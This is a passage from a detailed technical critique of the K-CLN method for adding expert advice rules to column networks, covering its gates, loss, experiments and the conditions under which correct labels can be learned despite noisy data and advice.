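Das and colleagues compare the gates to attention mechanisms, which let a network give more weight to some inputs than to others. In their view, a positive gradient increases the contribution of the advised articles and links, and a negative one reduces it.

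But a gate multiplies a signal regardless of its direction, so a gate above 1 also strengthens evidence against the preferred label. Suppose the third label has a negligible score and B's score for type 2 is 0.85 lower than its score for type 1, so type 2 has a probability of 0.30. B's own words contribute −1.35 to this difference, and its neighbours contribute +0.50. The rule prefers type 2, α is 1, and the gate is 2.01. For simplicity, the gates act only in the last hidden layer, which has no biases and passes on positive values.

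| Change | Type 2 score minus type 1 score | Probability of type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.35 + 0.50 = −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gates on words and neighbours | −2.72 + 1.01 = −1.71 | 0.15 |
| Gate on neighbours only | −1.35 + 1.01 = −0.34 | 0.42 |
| Fixed bonus of 1 for type 2 | −0.85 + 1 = +0.15 | 0.54 |

With both gates on, the advice to prefer type 2 halves the probability of type 2. The advice gradient then rises from 0.70 to 0.85, so the next gate is even larger. If the weights stayed the same, the probability would end up at about 0.11.

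The two gates together have the same effect as doubling all the scores, which makes the network more confident without changing its decision. Temperature scaling, a common method that *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) describes, adjusts a trained network's confidence in this way. If type 2 had already scored highest, the gates would have made the network more confident in it.

The outcome is better when the gate acts only on the neighbours and the neighbours favour type 2. This may be what Das and colleagues had in mind, since the obesity rule is about a cited article, whose content could well point to type 2. Even then, the gate enlarges C's contribution along with A's. The context mask identifies the link between B and A, but the gate in the equation multiplies the average over everything B is linked to.

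The bonus in the last row resembles the approach of KENN, a later method for adding rules to networks for linked data. *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks for relational domains* (2022) describes an extra layer that adds a correction to the network's output scores, chosen to bring each rule closer to true. Adding to type 2's score always raises type 2's probability, whichever label had the highest score before.

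It is also unclear how a gate could be smaller than 1 in the diabetes task. Proposition 1 uses the gradient for the preferred label's own score. This gradient is 1 minus a probability, so it is never negative. The gradients for the other two labels are negative, but the papers do not explain how three numbers become one gate. In a yes-or-no task with a single output, the probability of yes, advice for "no" produces a negative gradient. If the network gives yes a probability of 0.7, the gradient is −0.7 and the gate at an α of 1 is about 0.5. Halving every signal would lower the probability of yes to 0.60. If the network has no biases, shrinking the signals further could not lower the probability below 0.5, so advice for "no" could not overturn a "yes".

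Depth may multiply these effects. The gate in the equation has no layer index, which suggests that the same gate acts in all ten layers. In a plain stack of ten layers without biases, where an article's own signal dominates, a gate of 2.01 in every layer would enlarge the signal about 1,100 times. At an α of 0.2, the factor would be about 4. Highway layers would probably soften this, since they carry part of their input forward. The papers also do not show how a mask over words becomes a gate on hidden units. The entity mask has 500 entries per article, one for each word, while the hidden layers have 40 units.

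### How the gates affect learning

The gates may help even if their immediate effect on a prediction is wrong, because they also affect how training changes the weights. By the chain rule, a gate that multiplies a signal also multiplies the gradient for that signal's weights. The label in the data still determines the gradient's direction.

If the data correctly label B as type 2, the push on the weights for the neighbours' signal is 0.70 without a gate. With a gate on the neighbours only, the prediction improves to 0.42, so the error is 0.58, and multiplying it by 2.01 gives a push of about 1.18. The network therefore learns faster from an article on which it disagreed with a correct rule. This could be one reason K-CLN needed fewer passes through the data than a plain column network in the published tests.

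If the data wrongly label B as type 1, the push towards type 1 is 0.30 without the gate. With the gate, the error is 0.42 and the push is about 0.84, so the correct rule has nearly tripled the wrong label's influence. Under the weighted objective with an α of 1, the same rule would have cancelled that influence entirely.

The gates can change which solution the network finds, and how quickly. They may also help it generalise from a small sample, if they direct it towards useful links. However, the loss is still lowest when the network predicts the labels in the data, including the wrong ones.

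### The order of training

The algorithm starts with every advice gradient at zero, so all the gates are 1 during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). After each epoch, it computes the label probabilities for all the articles and stores the new advice gradients, which it uses to set the gates for the next epoch.

The delay is a practical compromise. Das and colleagues built K-CLN with Keras, a software library in which a hidden layer cannot easily access the probabilities at the top of the network, so they saved the probabilities at the end of each epoch and supplied them to the hidden layers as inputs. Backpropagation treats these inputs as constants, so it does not adjust the network specifically to shrink the gates or the underlying disagreement with the rules. An advice term in the loss would have led training to reduce both.

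The algorithm sets all the network's parameters to zero at the start, which cannot be literally correct. In a network with ReLU units, this would make every hidden value zero, so the output weights would receive no gradient. Because those weights are also zero, no gradient would reach the layers below. Only the output biases could change, so the network would learn to give every article the same probabilities. The gates would not help because they would be multiplying zeros. The real program presumably started from small random numbers.

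### The missing advice term

Proposition 2 and the algorithm describe different methods. In the proposition, the loss includes an advice term, weighted by α, that raises the score of the preferred label. The algorithm in the April 2019 version multiplies the original data loss by 1 − α and otherwise uses α only to compute the gates. All three versions state that the gates "do not alter the loss". The advice likelihood is therefore not part of the loss that training minimises, and its gradient only sets the size of the gates.

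Without an advice term, the factor 1 − α only scales the loss. Multiplying the whole loss by 0.8 doesn't change which parameters minimise it. It can change the size of the training steps, depending on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the parameters.

With plain gradient descent, each step is proportional to the gradient, so an α of 0.2 shortens every step by a fifth, just as lowering the learning rate by a fifth would. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If a gradient of 0.60 shrinks to 0.48, the measure shrinks in the same proportion and the step stays the same. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) notes that the size of a plain gradient step depends on both the learning rate and the gradient, while the size of an Adam step depends only on the learning rate. *Unit Scaling*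 (2023), crediting Kingma and Ba, states that multiplying the gradients by a positive constant leaves Adam's steps unchanged provided that a small stabilising number in Adam's formula is zero, though in practice it is tiny rather than zero.

Pham and colleagues chose between Adam and RMSprop, both of which divide gradients by their recent size. Das and colleagues kept the original settings apart from their own additions. The factor 1 − α therefore probably had almost no effect in K-CLN for any α below 1.

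When α is exactly 1, the factor is zero, so the loss is zero whatever the network predicts. Every gradient is then zero, and the parameters never move from their starting values. Adam does not change this, because it can only rescale the zero gradients. Yet Das and colleagues used an α of 1 in all their main experiments with good advice, and the networks clearly learned. They argue that the advice affects only some of the articles and links, so a high weight is reasonable if the advice is free of errors. This explains the choice of strong gates, but not how a network could learn from a loss multiplied by zero.

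The program may have included the advice likelihood in the loss, as in Proposition 2. At an α of 1, it would then have learned only from the preferred labels on covered articles, with the data labels counting only when rules tied. This is hard to believe for the diabetes articles, which had just four rules. By the end of training, K-CLN matched a network trained on the labels, which would have been unlikely if it had learned only to repeat four rules.

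It seems more likely that the program left the data loss at full strength and used α only in the gates. This fits the good results at an α of 1 and the statement that the gates do not alter the loss. It also fits K-CLN being the same as a plain column network at an α of 0, since all the gates are then 1. But it contradicts the algorithm and the discussion in the papers, where Das and colleagues expect good data to counteract bad advice with a weight of 1 − α. On this reading, the data always had a weight of 1, and a lower α protected the network from bad advice only by bringing the gates closer to 1.

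The papers also leave open whether the gates stay on when the trained network classifies new articles. The program could compute them, because the rules depend on words and citations and the network supplies its own probabilities. The rules would then affect the test predictions directly, rather than only through the weights learned in training. The 2021 version by Das and colleagues links to the datasets but not to the K-CLN code, which would show whether the gates stay on and what the loss contained.

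## Tests of the column network with right and wrong advice

Das and colleagues tested the K-CLN program on four collections of linked text, although it is unclear exactly how the program used α. They wanted to know whether advice improves predictions when labelled examples are scarce, whether it speeds up learning, and how much harm wrong advice does.

| Dataset | Examples | Links | Features per example | Task |
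|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes articles | 19,717 | 44,338 (citations) | 500 | Type 1, type 2 or neither |
| Corporate messages | 3,119 | about 1,000,000 (same source group) | 750 | Information, action or dialogue |
| Debate posts | 6,662 | about 25,000 (same author or same thread) | 500 | For or against |
| Disaster tweets | 8,000 | 35,000 (same author or same location) | 504 | Relevant to a disaster or not |

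The corporate messages come from the finance sector, and the label gives the purpose of each message. They have far more links than the other examples, with hundreds per message compared with four or five per diabetes article. A column network averages over all of an example's neighbours, so a rule about one particular neighbour would have little effect on these messages.

The inputs for the disaster tweets include confidence scores, which apparently come from the crowd workers who labelled the tweets. Both networks in the comparison received these scores, so neither had an unfair advantage, but the results may not carry over to new tweets, which would have no such scores.

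Das and colleagues set aside 40 per cent of each dataset for testing and drew training samples of increasing size from the rest, from 3 to 48 per cent of the whole dataset. For the debates, this meant training on 200 to about 3,200 posts and testing on about 2,665. To measure the speed of learning, they fixed the sample at 24 per cent and tracked the scores from epoch to epoch. All results are averages over five runs.

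The only baseline was a column network without advice. Every network had ten hidden layers of 40 units, the setting that Pham and colleagues had found best for the diabetes articles. For other tasks, they had chosen 10 units for predicting delays in software projects and 30 for film genres. The plain network may therefore have performed below its best on the other three datasets, though so may K-CLN.

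The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the network's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of real positives that it finds). For three-label tasks, Das and colleagues report micro-F1 (equivalent to accuracy) and macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. For two-label tasks, they report F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how well the network ranks the examples. None of these scores measures whether the network's probabilities are right.

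### Where the rules came from

Das and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, from "simple inspection and understanding of the domains". They used four rules for the diabetes articles, of which the obesity rule was the longest, and six for the debates. They suggest that knowledge from real physicians could work even better. One of the disaster rules needed no expertise at all:

*If a tweet's author usually posts tweets that are not about disasters, prefer "not relevant".*

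It is not obvious how a program would check this condition, because the preference rules that Das and colleagues define can mention an example's features and links, but not what an author usually posts. If the program inferred this from the labels of the author's other tweets, errors in those labels would also have affected the advice.

Elsewhere in the 2021 version, Das and colleagues write that experts typically give advice before they see the data, so the advice is independent of the labels. Rules that come from inspecting a dataset are less independent. If the inspection included test examples, the rules may fit those examples better than an outside expert's rules would.

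### Results with good advice

All the main tests used α = 1, the value at which the published algorithm could not have learned anything. The paper plots the results as curves and gives no scores in the text, so only the direction of each difference is certain.

| Dataset | Learning speed (24% of data) | Final score (24% of data) | Effect of sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes articles | Faster with advice | Same | Better with advice at every size |
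| Corporate messages | Faster with advice | Better with advice | Better micro-F1 with small samples, similar with large ones |
| Debate posts | Faster with advice | Better with advice | Versions differ |
| Disaster tweets | Faster with advice | Same | Better with advice at every size |

The most consistent benefit was learning in fewer epochs. This may not reduce computing time, because matching rules and updating gates in K-CLN also takes time. Das and colleagues do not report running times.

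The results for the diabetes articles and disaster tweets are hard to reconcile. With 24 per cent of the data, K-CLN and the plain network eventually reached the same score, yet K-CLN supposedly did better at every sample size from 3 to 48 per cent. Perhaps training in the second test stopped before the plain network had caught up, or perhaps the differences were very small. Das and colleagues call their results with small samples statistically superior but name no statistical test.

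For the debates, the June 2019 workshop version by Das and colleagues limits the gain to samples below about 35 per cent of the data, or roughly 2,300 posts. The April 2019 and 2021 versions mention no such limit. The benefit is therefore better established for small samples than for large ones, as one would expect if the rules mainly supply information that the network could learn from more labels.

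On the corporate messages, macro-F1 was similar with and without advice, except with very small samples, where K-CLN did better. Das and colleagues suggest that the effect averaged out because the advice applied to only some labels. But averaging over three labels would dilute an improvement on one of them, not remove it, so advice may also have improved results on common labels and worsened them on rare ones.

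Suppose 80 of 100 messages are information, 10 are action and 10 are dialogue. One network labels 70, 6 and 6 of them correctly, and a second labels 74, 5 and 5 correctly. If each network's errors on information messages are split equally between the other two labels, and it mislabels action and dialogue messages only as information, the second network has higher accuracy than the first (84 per cent against 82) but lower macro-F1 (0.67 against 0.68). Scores for each label would show whether something like this happened.

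### Flipping the rules

To imitate wrong advice, Das and colleagues changed the preferred labels in their debate rules to labels they believed were wrong. With only two labels, this means swapping "for" and "against". They then trained K-CLN with α at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, again with samples of different sizes.

With α at 0.2 and 0.4, the wrong advice did little harm. At higher values, both F1 and the ranking measure got worse. Das and colleagues conclude that K-CLN performs well even with wrong advice as long as α is no more than 0.5. They did not test 0.5, so the limit lies somewhere between 0.4 and the next value they tested. They report similar behaviour on the other datasets but show results only for the debates.

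According to both 2019 versions, wrong advice at the two low values improved the scores at some sample sizes. This could be chance, since each point is an average of only five runs. The gates may also have had a side effect on the speed of learning that improved the scores.

Low weights are useful only if good advice still helps at those weights, and the published tests don't show whether it does. All the main results with good advice use an α of 1, and all the results at 0.2 and 0.4 use wrong advice. If good advice loses most of its benefit by 0.4, an α of 0.4 protects the user from bad rules mainly by switching the rules off. The program probably used α only to set the strength of the gates, and if so, the tests also provide little evidence about the weighted objective itself.

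Flipping every rule at once is also an unusual kind of error. If a rule is right about 80 per cent of the posts it covers, flipping it raises its advice error rate from 20 to 80 per cent. An expert is much less likely to get every rule backwards than to give five good rules and a bad one, or a rule that fails on one kind of case, as the obesity rule may do with misdiagnosed patients. In K-CLN's majority vote, the good rules could outvote a single bad one wherever they cover the same examples, but flipping all the rules flips the vote too.

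Das and colleagues also saw performance drop when samples were very small, and describe this as the difficulty of learning from noisy data and noisy advice together. But they had not added any errors to the labels. A network trained on only 200 posts has too little data, which is a different problem from noisy data, and it would probably score low with any advice.

The papers give no procedure for choosing α. Das and colleagues set α to 1 when they believed the advice was good and recommend low values when it may be wrong, so the user has to know in advance how reliable the rules are. They leave it to future research to estimate that reliability by tracking the advisers' expertise.

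### Adding more rules

The 2021 version by Das and colleagues adds a test of how much advice the network needs. They varied the number of good rules for the debates, from none to more than the six used in the main experiments. Using more than six helped a little with small samples, but not significantly. They attribute this to having supplied the most important rules first.

This order makes it impossible to separate the number of rules from their quality. The seventh rule may have added little because six rules are enough, because it was weaker than the others, or because it covered posts that earlier rules already covered. Adding the same rules in several random orders would have helped separate these effects. Das and colleagues also don't report how many posts the rules covered or how often the rules were right, so it is unclear whether six rules changed the predictions for most posts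 or only a few.

### Tests without known label errors

Das and colleagues give two reasons for using a single baseline. They wanted to show what advice adds to column networks, and they considered their problem different from the one that most methods for noisy labels address. They cite two differences: their noise is systematic, and K-CLN uses linked data, in which most possible links do not exist.

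Later work gives some support to the argument about linked data. Kumar and Hemachandra (2026), in *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution*, write that ordinary methods for noisy labels consistently underperform on linked data, even after researchers rebuild them around a network designed for it. In a wider comparison, they added known shares of errors to the training labels of Cora, a standard set of linked research papers, and measured the accuracy of about a dozen methods. In symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the others. In pairwise noise, errors always replace a given label with the same other label.

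| Method | Symmetric, 10% | Symmetric, 50% | Pairwise, 10% | Pairwise, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph network | 86.1% | 79.3% | 85.1% | 63.1% |
| Co-teaching+ (a general method for noisy labels) | 81.2% | 70.7% | 78.6% | 65.8% |
| NRGNN (a method for linked data) | 83.9% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 69.1% |

The plain network beats both special methods under symmetric noise but loses to both when pairwise noise reaches 40 per cent. A method's rank depends on the kind and amount of noise, which is a reason to run the comparison even when the methods rest on different assumptions. The comparison would have been harder to do well in 2019. *NoisyGL* (2024), which describes itself as the first comprehensive benchmark for graph networks with noisy labels, attributes the lack of an earlier one to differences in datasets, splits and preprocessing.

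*Graph Neural Networks with Coarse- and Fine-Grained Division for Mitigating Label Sparsity* (2024) reports that when noise in the PubMed data rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the performance of a plain graph network fell by 9.0 per cent if the noise was symmetric and by 14.1 per cent if it was pairwise. The performance of a method designed to resist noise fell by 4.1 and 6.5 per cent respectively. It would be useful to know whether four rules about diabetes could reduce the losses as much.

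Even pairwise noise is only partly systematic, because it always replaces a given label with the same wrong one but the affected examples are chosen at random. To imitate the errors that K-CLN is meant to correct, a researcher would have to mislabel a recognisable group, such as all type 1 articles that mention adult patients, and supply a rule that covers it.

Testing whether advice corrects wrong labels would require correct test labels. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they had no gold-standard labels, so any systematic errors in their datasets probably affected the training and test examples alike. If the labels are wrong for one recognisable tenth of the posts, a network that learns them perfectly, errors included, scores 100 per cent, while one that uses advice to correct the errors scores 90. The K-CLN tests therefore can't show whether advice corrected any wrong labels, and any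 corrections may have lowered the network's score.

A small set of carefully checked labels would make such corrections visible. Kumar and Hemachandra (2025), in *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs*, assume that experts can check just under 2 per cent of the examples and use this clean set to find wrong labels among the rest. For the diabetes articles, experts would need to check fewer than 400 abstracts.

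## When the right label can and cannot be learned

K-CLN is meant for data with wrong labels, and the rules a person can supply are nearly always wrong about some cases. Yet Das and colleagues write in the 2021 version that the "correct label distribution is not learnable" if both the data and the advice are sub-optimal, and later that "the concept is not learnable (as with any algorithm)" if both are noisy. If this were true, the method would fail in most of the situations where anyone would want to use it.

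They give no proof, and the two sentences make different claims. A label distribution is a set of probabilities, whereas learning a concept normally means getting the labels right. "Noisy" is also vague, since it could mean that 1% of the labels are wrong or that 90% are.

### The optimum is a mixture

Das and colleagues derive the gradient of the weighted objective but not the probabilities it leads to. The derivation below and the resulting thresholds do not come from any of the papers. They assume that the network can give every kind of example its own probabilities, that training reaches the optimum of the weighted objective, and that there are enough examples for the label frequencies to have settled. A kind is a group of examples with identical inputs.

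Take one kind of article, and suppose the rules cover every article of that kind. Let dₖ be the share of these articles with label k in the data, and aₖ the share for which the rules prefer label k. The average of the weighted objective over these articles is

(1 − α) Σ dₖ log pₖ + α Σ aₖ log pₖ = Σ mₖ log pₖ, with mₖ = (1 − α) dₖ + α aₖ.

The numbers mₖ are never negative and add up to 1, so they form a set of probabilities themselves. The right-hand side is then the cross-entropy between m and p, multiplied by −1. By Gibbs' inequality, it is largest when p equals m:

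pₖ = (1 − α) dₖ + α aₖ

The network learns a mixture of the label frequencies in the data and those in the advice. If 70 per cent of the labels are type 1 and the rules always prefer type 2, a network trained with an advice weight α of 0.25 gives type 1 a probability of 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525. Training on more articles of the same sort doesn't change this probability.

If the rules cover only a share c of the articles of a given kind, the advice term has fewer entries, and its effective weight falls from α to αc / (1 − α + αc). If α is 0.5 and the rules cover half the articles, the weight is one third. Where no rule applies, the weight is zero and the network learns the label frequencies in the data.

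These results describe the objective in Proposition 2, which the K-CLN program may not have used, so its test results need not follow them.

### Which label comes first

Suppose there are only two labels, and all the articles of a kind have the same true label. The share of wrong labels among them is the data error rate, ρ, and the share for which the rule prefers the wrong label is the advice error rate, ω. The right label then gets a probability of (1 − α)(1 − ρ) + α(1 − ω). It comes first if this is more than ½, which is the case exactly when

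(1 − α)(½ − ρ) + α(½ − ω) > 0.

Each bracket containing ½ measures how far a source's accuracy is from chance. If one source is right more than half the time and the other is wrong more than half the time, the learned label switches between right and wrong at α = (½ − ρ) / (ω − ρ).

| Data error rate | Advice error rate | Values of α that give the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Below 0.5 |
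| 0.2 | 1 | Below 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 0 | Above about 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | All |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | None |

Clean data can outweigh a rule that is always wrong, provided that the rule gets less than half the weight. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong as well, the network still learns the right label as long as the rule's weight, α, is below 0.375. In the third row, most of the labels are wrong, but a correct rule needs a weight of only about 0.29 to overcome them.

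The fourth row most clearly contradicts the claim that noisy data and noisy advice make a concept unlearnable. The data are wrong 40 per cent of the time and the advice 30 per cent, so the right label gets a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 whatever the value of α. The claim holds for this objective only in the last row, where both sources are usually wrong.

The words "as with any algorithm" also conflict with long-established theory. In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed learning from labels that each have the same chance, below one half, of being flipped. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why learning is still possible under this kind of noise. Suppose a classifier is wrong about a share e of examples, and the noise flips a share η of the labels. The classifier disagrees with a label if it is wrong and the label is intact,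 or if it is right and the label is flipped. Its disagreement rate is therefore

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η)e.

When 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, a classifier with a true error rate of 10 per cent disagrees with 26 per cent of the labels, and one with a true error rate of 20 per cent disagrees with 32 per cent. The gap is narrower, but the better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels, so an algorithm can find it with enough data.

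With three labels, a network can learn the right one even if the training data and the rules are both usually wrong. Suppose a group of articles is about type 1 diabetes. In the data, 45 per cent are labelled type 1 and 55 per cent type 2. The rules prefer type 1 for 45 per cent and "neither" for the other 55 per cent. With α at 0.5, type 1 gets a probability of 0.45 and the other two labels get 0.275 each. Type 1 stays the most probable label for any α between about 0.18 and 0.82, because the data and the rules make different mistakes.

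### One α for many kinds of article

Each error rate in these formulas applies to one kind of example, and an average over the whole dataset can hide a high one. If 70 per cent of the labels are wrong in a recognisable tenth of the articles and 3.3 per cent are wrong in the rest, the overall error rate is only 10 per cent, but the network still learns the wrong label for that tenth.

*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) shows that label noise can be concentrated on particular examples. It compares ten separate rounds of errors for each of several kinds of noise. Under uniform noise, no example was more likely to be mislabeled than others in its category, while noise generated with a large language model repeatedly affected the same examples.

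The same caution applies to the rules. Suppose the obesity rule gives the right label to 80 per cent of the articles it covers. If its failures are scattered among articles that look alike, ω is 0.2 and the rule helps at any weight. But if the other 20 per cent are recognisably different, for instance because they discuss type 1 diabetes in overweight adults, ω is 1 for them and 0 for the rest. A flexible network can tell the two groups apart, so it can learn the wrong label for the articles on which the rule fails, even though the rule is usually right.

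A single α then has to suit every kind. If the rule is always wrong about one kind with clean labels, α must be below 0.5. If it is right about another kind where 70 per cent of the labels are wrong, α must be above 0.29. Any α between 0.29 and 0.5 works for both. But if 20 per cent of the labels are wrong in the first kind and 90 per cent in the second, α must be below 0.375 and above 0.44. No α satisfies both conditions, even though most labels are right for the first kind and the rule is right for the second.

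### The right probabilities

Good advice can also make the network overconfident. Suppose 80 per cent of a group of articles are about type 2 diabetes, and the data record this correctly. The rule prefers type 2, which is the best single guess. With α at 0.5, the network learns a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 for type 2, which is too high. Only an α of 0 gives exactly 0.8.

Errors in the labels and in the advice can cancel. If wrong labels reduce the recorded share of type 2 from 80 to 70 per cent, the network learns a probability of 0.7 + 0.3α for type 2, which equals the true 0.8 when α is one third. With two labels, some α gives the true probability whenever that probability lies between the frequency in the data and the frequency in the advice. So even the claim about label distributions is too strong if "not learnable" means that no setting of the method produces the right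 answer. But someone would need to know the true share or the error rate already to choose the correct α, because it can't be determined from the noisy labels and the rule alone.

### When the push does not fade

The 2015 objective is less forgiving of wrong rules, because the advice push in the gradient that Odom and colleagues used does not fade. If the share of yes labels in the data is d, and the rules for yes outnumber the rules against it by n, the two parts of the gradient balance at

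P = d + nα / (1 − α).

Suppose every label is correctly yes and one rule wrongly favours no, so that d is 1 and n is −1. The probability of yes falls below ½ once α / (1 − α) exceeds ½, which happens when α exceeds one third. If two rules make the same mistake, n is −2 and the limit on α drops to one fifth. With r such rules, the limit is 1 / (2r + 1).

| Situation | Weighted likelihood | 2015 objective, one rule | 2015 objective, two agreeing rules |
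|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, wrong advice | Below 0.5 | Below 0.33 | Below 0.20 |
| 20% of labels wrong, wrong advice | Below 0.375 | Below 0.23 | Below 0.13 |
| 70% of labels wrong, right advice | Above 0.29 | Above 0.17 | Above 0.09 |

The lower limits in the last row help to explain why the 2015 tests went so well, since correct rules needed very little weight to overcome bad labels. But over most of the recommended range of 0.25 to 0.75, a single wrong rule would overturn perfectly clean data. Because K-CLN takes a majority vote, extra rules would not lower the limit in its weighted likelihood.

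### Advice as a fixed number of examples

With a fixed α, increasing the number of correct labels from a thousand to ten million does not help the network overcome a wrong rule, because the advice likelihood grows as fast as the data likelihood.

An alternative is to treat the rule as a fixed number of imaginary labelled examples, known as pseudo-examples. With n real examples of a kind and m pseudo-examples, the network learns

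pₖ = (n dₖ + m aₖ) / (n + m).

This is the same mixture with α = m / (n + m), so α shrinks as the number of real examples grows. The table gives the probability of the right label when the rule counts as 100 pseudo-examples.

| Real examples | Clean labels, wrong advice | 70% of labels wrong, right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
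| Any number, with α fixed at 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

With clean labels, the harm done by the wrong rule fades as the number of examples grows. The overconfidence caused by a right rule fades too. In the earlier example with a true probability of 0.8, the network would learn 0.82 after 1,000 examples. But if the labels are systematically wrong, the effect of good advice also fades, and the wrong label becomes the more probable one after 250 examples. The rule penalties of Fung and colleagues had the same weakness. A fixed α of 0.4 gives the right label in both columns however many examples there are, though never with much confidence.

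Statisticians know pseudo-examples well from Bayesian analysis, in which a prior describes what somebody believes before seeing the new data. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen's power prior, published in 2000, builds such a prior from an earlier dataset. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

θ stands for the unknown parameters, L is the likelihood and π₀ is an initial prior. Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplier on the old data's log-likelihood. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets this as adding a₀ × n₀ patients to the current study from an outside study of n₀ patients. When the outcome is yes or no, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* shows that the method multiplies the old counts by a₀ and adds them to the counts in the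 initial prior.

For example, suppose 60 of 200 patients responded to a treatment in an old trial and a₀ is 0.1. The old trial then counts as 6 patients who responded and 14 who didn't. Ignoring the initial prior, if 40 of 80 new patients respond, the combined estimate is 46 out of 100. If 490 of 980 respond, it is 496 out of 1,000, so the old trial hardly affects the estimate.

The weighted objective also fits this pattern. Dividing it by 1 − α, which does not move the optimum, gives the data log-likelihood plus α / (1 − α) times the advice log-likelihood. The multiplier corresponds to a₀ and the advice to the old dataset, but the advice gains an entry whenever the rule covers another training example, so its influence never fades. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* restricts a₀ to at most 1, on the grounds that it generally makes no sense to give old data more weight than current data.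 The equivalent limit on α is 0.5. That limit is sensible in a trial with reliable measurements, but if all the training labels were wrong, a larger α would be needed for a correct rule to override them.

How much should old data count? Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, gives a formula for the a₀ that leads to the best predictions of the new data. When the unknown is a single probability, the formula is

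a₀ = 1 / (2N₀D + 1),

where N₀ is the size of the old dataset and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its distribution is from the new one. If the two are identical, D is 0 and the old data deserve full weight. Any difference puts a ceiling of 1 / (2D) on the number of old observations worth counting, however many there are. With a success rate of 30 per cent in the old data and 50 per cent in the new, D is 0.0823 and the ceiling is about six. With rates of 45 and 50 per cent, it is about 100.

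In the first case, using 1,000 old observations at full weight is much worse than discounting them. Reznik's exact calculation for 4,096 new observations gives a total excess log-loss of 67.4 at full weight and 3.2 at the best weight. Reznik also shows that a₀ can stay fixed as new data arrive. If the old data count as E observations, their share of the prediction after t new ones is E / (E + t), which already falls at the right rate. With E at 6, this share is below 6 per cent after 100 new observations.

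This formula assumes the new data are correct, so it cannot protect correct advice from wrong labels. More systematic errors increase the divergence, which reduces the weight of the advice. Learning the power from the data has a similar bias. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022) prove in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that, for normal and yes-or-no data, a power learned in the usual way goes to 0 when the two datasets conflict but does not go to 1 when they agree.

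### Correcting noise without advice

If we know how often each label turns into each of the others, a program can often undo labeling errors without human rules, even when most of the labels are wrong.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to do this for two labels. (Nagarajan Natarajan is not the Natarajan of the advice papers.) Suppose 60 per cent of type 1 articles have the label type 2, and 10 per cent of type 2 articles have the label type 1. If the true probability of type 1 is t, the probability of finding the label type 1 is

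0.4t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.1 + 0.3t.

An article that is certainly about type 1 is labelled type 1 only 40 per cent of the time, so ordinary training gets it wrong. An article that is certainly about type 2 is labelled type 1 10 per cent of the time. Halfway between these rates is 0.25, so a program can answer "type 1" whenever the network's probability for that label exceeds 0.25 instead of 0.5. It can also recover t, the probability that the article is about type 1, by subtracting 0.1 from the network's probability and dividing the result by 0.3.

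Natarajan and colleagues also give a corrected loss that makes the network learn the true probabilities directly. Write ℓ₁ for the loss if the label were type 1 and ℓ₂ for the loss if it were type 2. With the error rates above, the program replaces the loss for a recorded type 1 by 3ℓ₁ − 2ℓ₂, and the loss for a recorded type 2 by 1.33ℓ₂ − 0.33ℓ₁. For an article truly about type 1, the average is

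0.4(3ℓ₁ − 2ℓ₂) + 0.6(1.33ℓ₂ − 0.33ℓ₁) = ℓ₁,

apart from rounding. For an article about type 2, the average is ℓ₂ in the same way. The errors cancel out on average, so with enough data the network learns what it would have learned from clean labels.

The method requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1. Here they sum to 0.7, and the correction divides by the remaining 0.3. As the sum approaches 1, this divisor approaches zero, the corrected losses become very large and the network needs far more data. At 1, the label is equally likely to be "type 1" whatever the article is about, so it contains no information. On an artificial dataset with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted, the methods of Natarajan and colleagues still achieved over 88 per cent accuracy.

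Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the idea to deep networks with any number of labels. They put the error rates in a table T, with a row for each true label that lists the chance of it appearing in the data as each possible label. Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T, as in the example above. Forward correction changes the prediction instead. If the network gives type 1 a probability of 0.9, the program converts this to a 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.37 chance of finding the label type 1, and compares that with the data. If T has an inverse, training with either correction on noisy labels has the same optimum as ordinary training on clean ones.

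When the error pattern is known, this is better than advice, because there is no α to choose and the network learns the right probabilities as well as the right label. It also shows again that a concept can be learned even when most of its labels are wrong.

Finding the table T is the difficult part. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from "perfect examples", which belong to one category with certainty. If a network trained on the noisy labels gives a perfect example of a type 1 article probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, those numbers are the first row of T. This works if the error rates depend only on the true label. If they also depend on the article, each kind of article needs its own table, and a perfect example of one kind may provide no information about another. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to add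 up to less than 1 for every input, because an average below 1 could hide kinds of input whose labels are uninformative or reversed.

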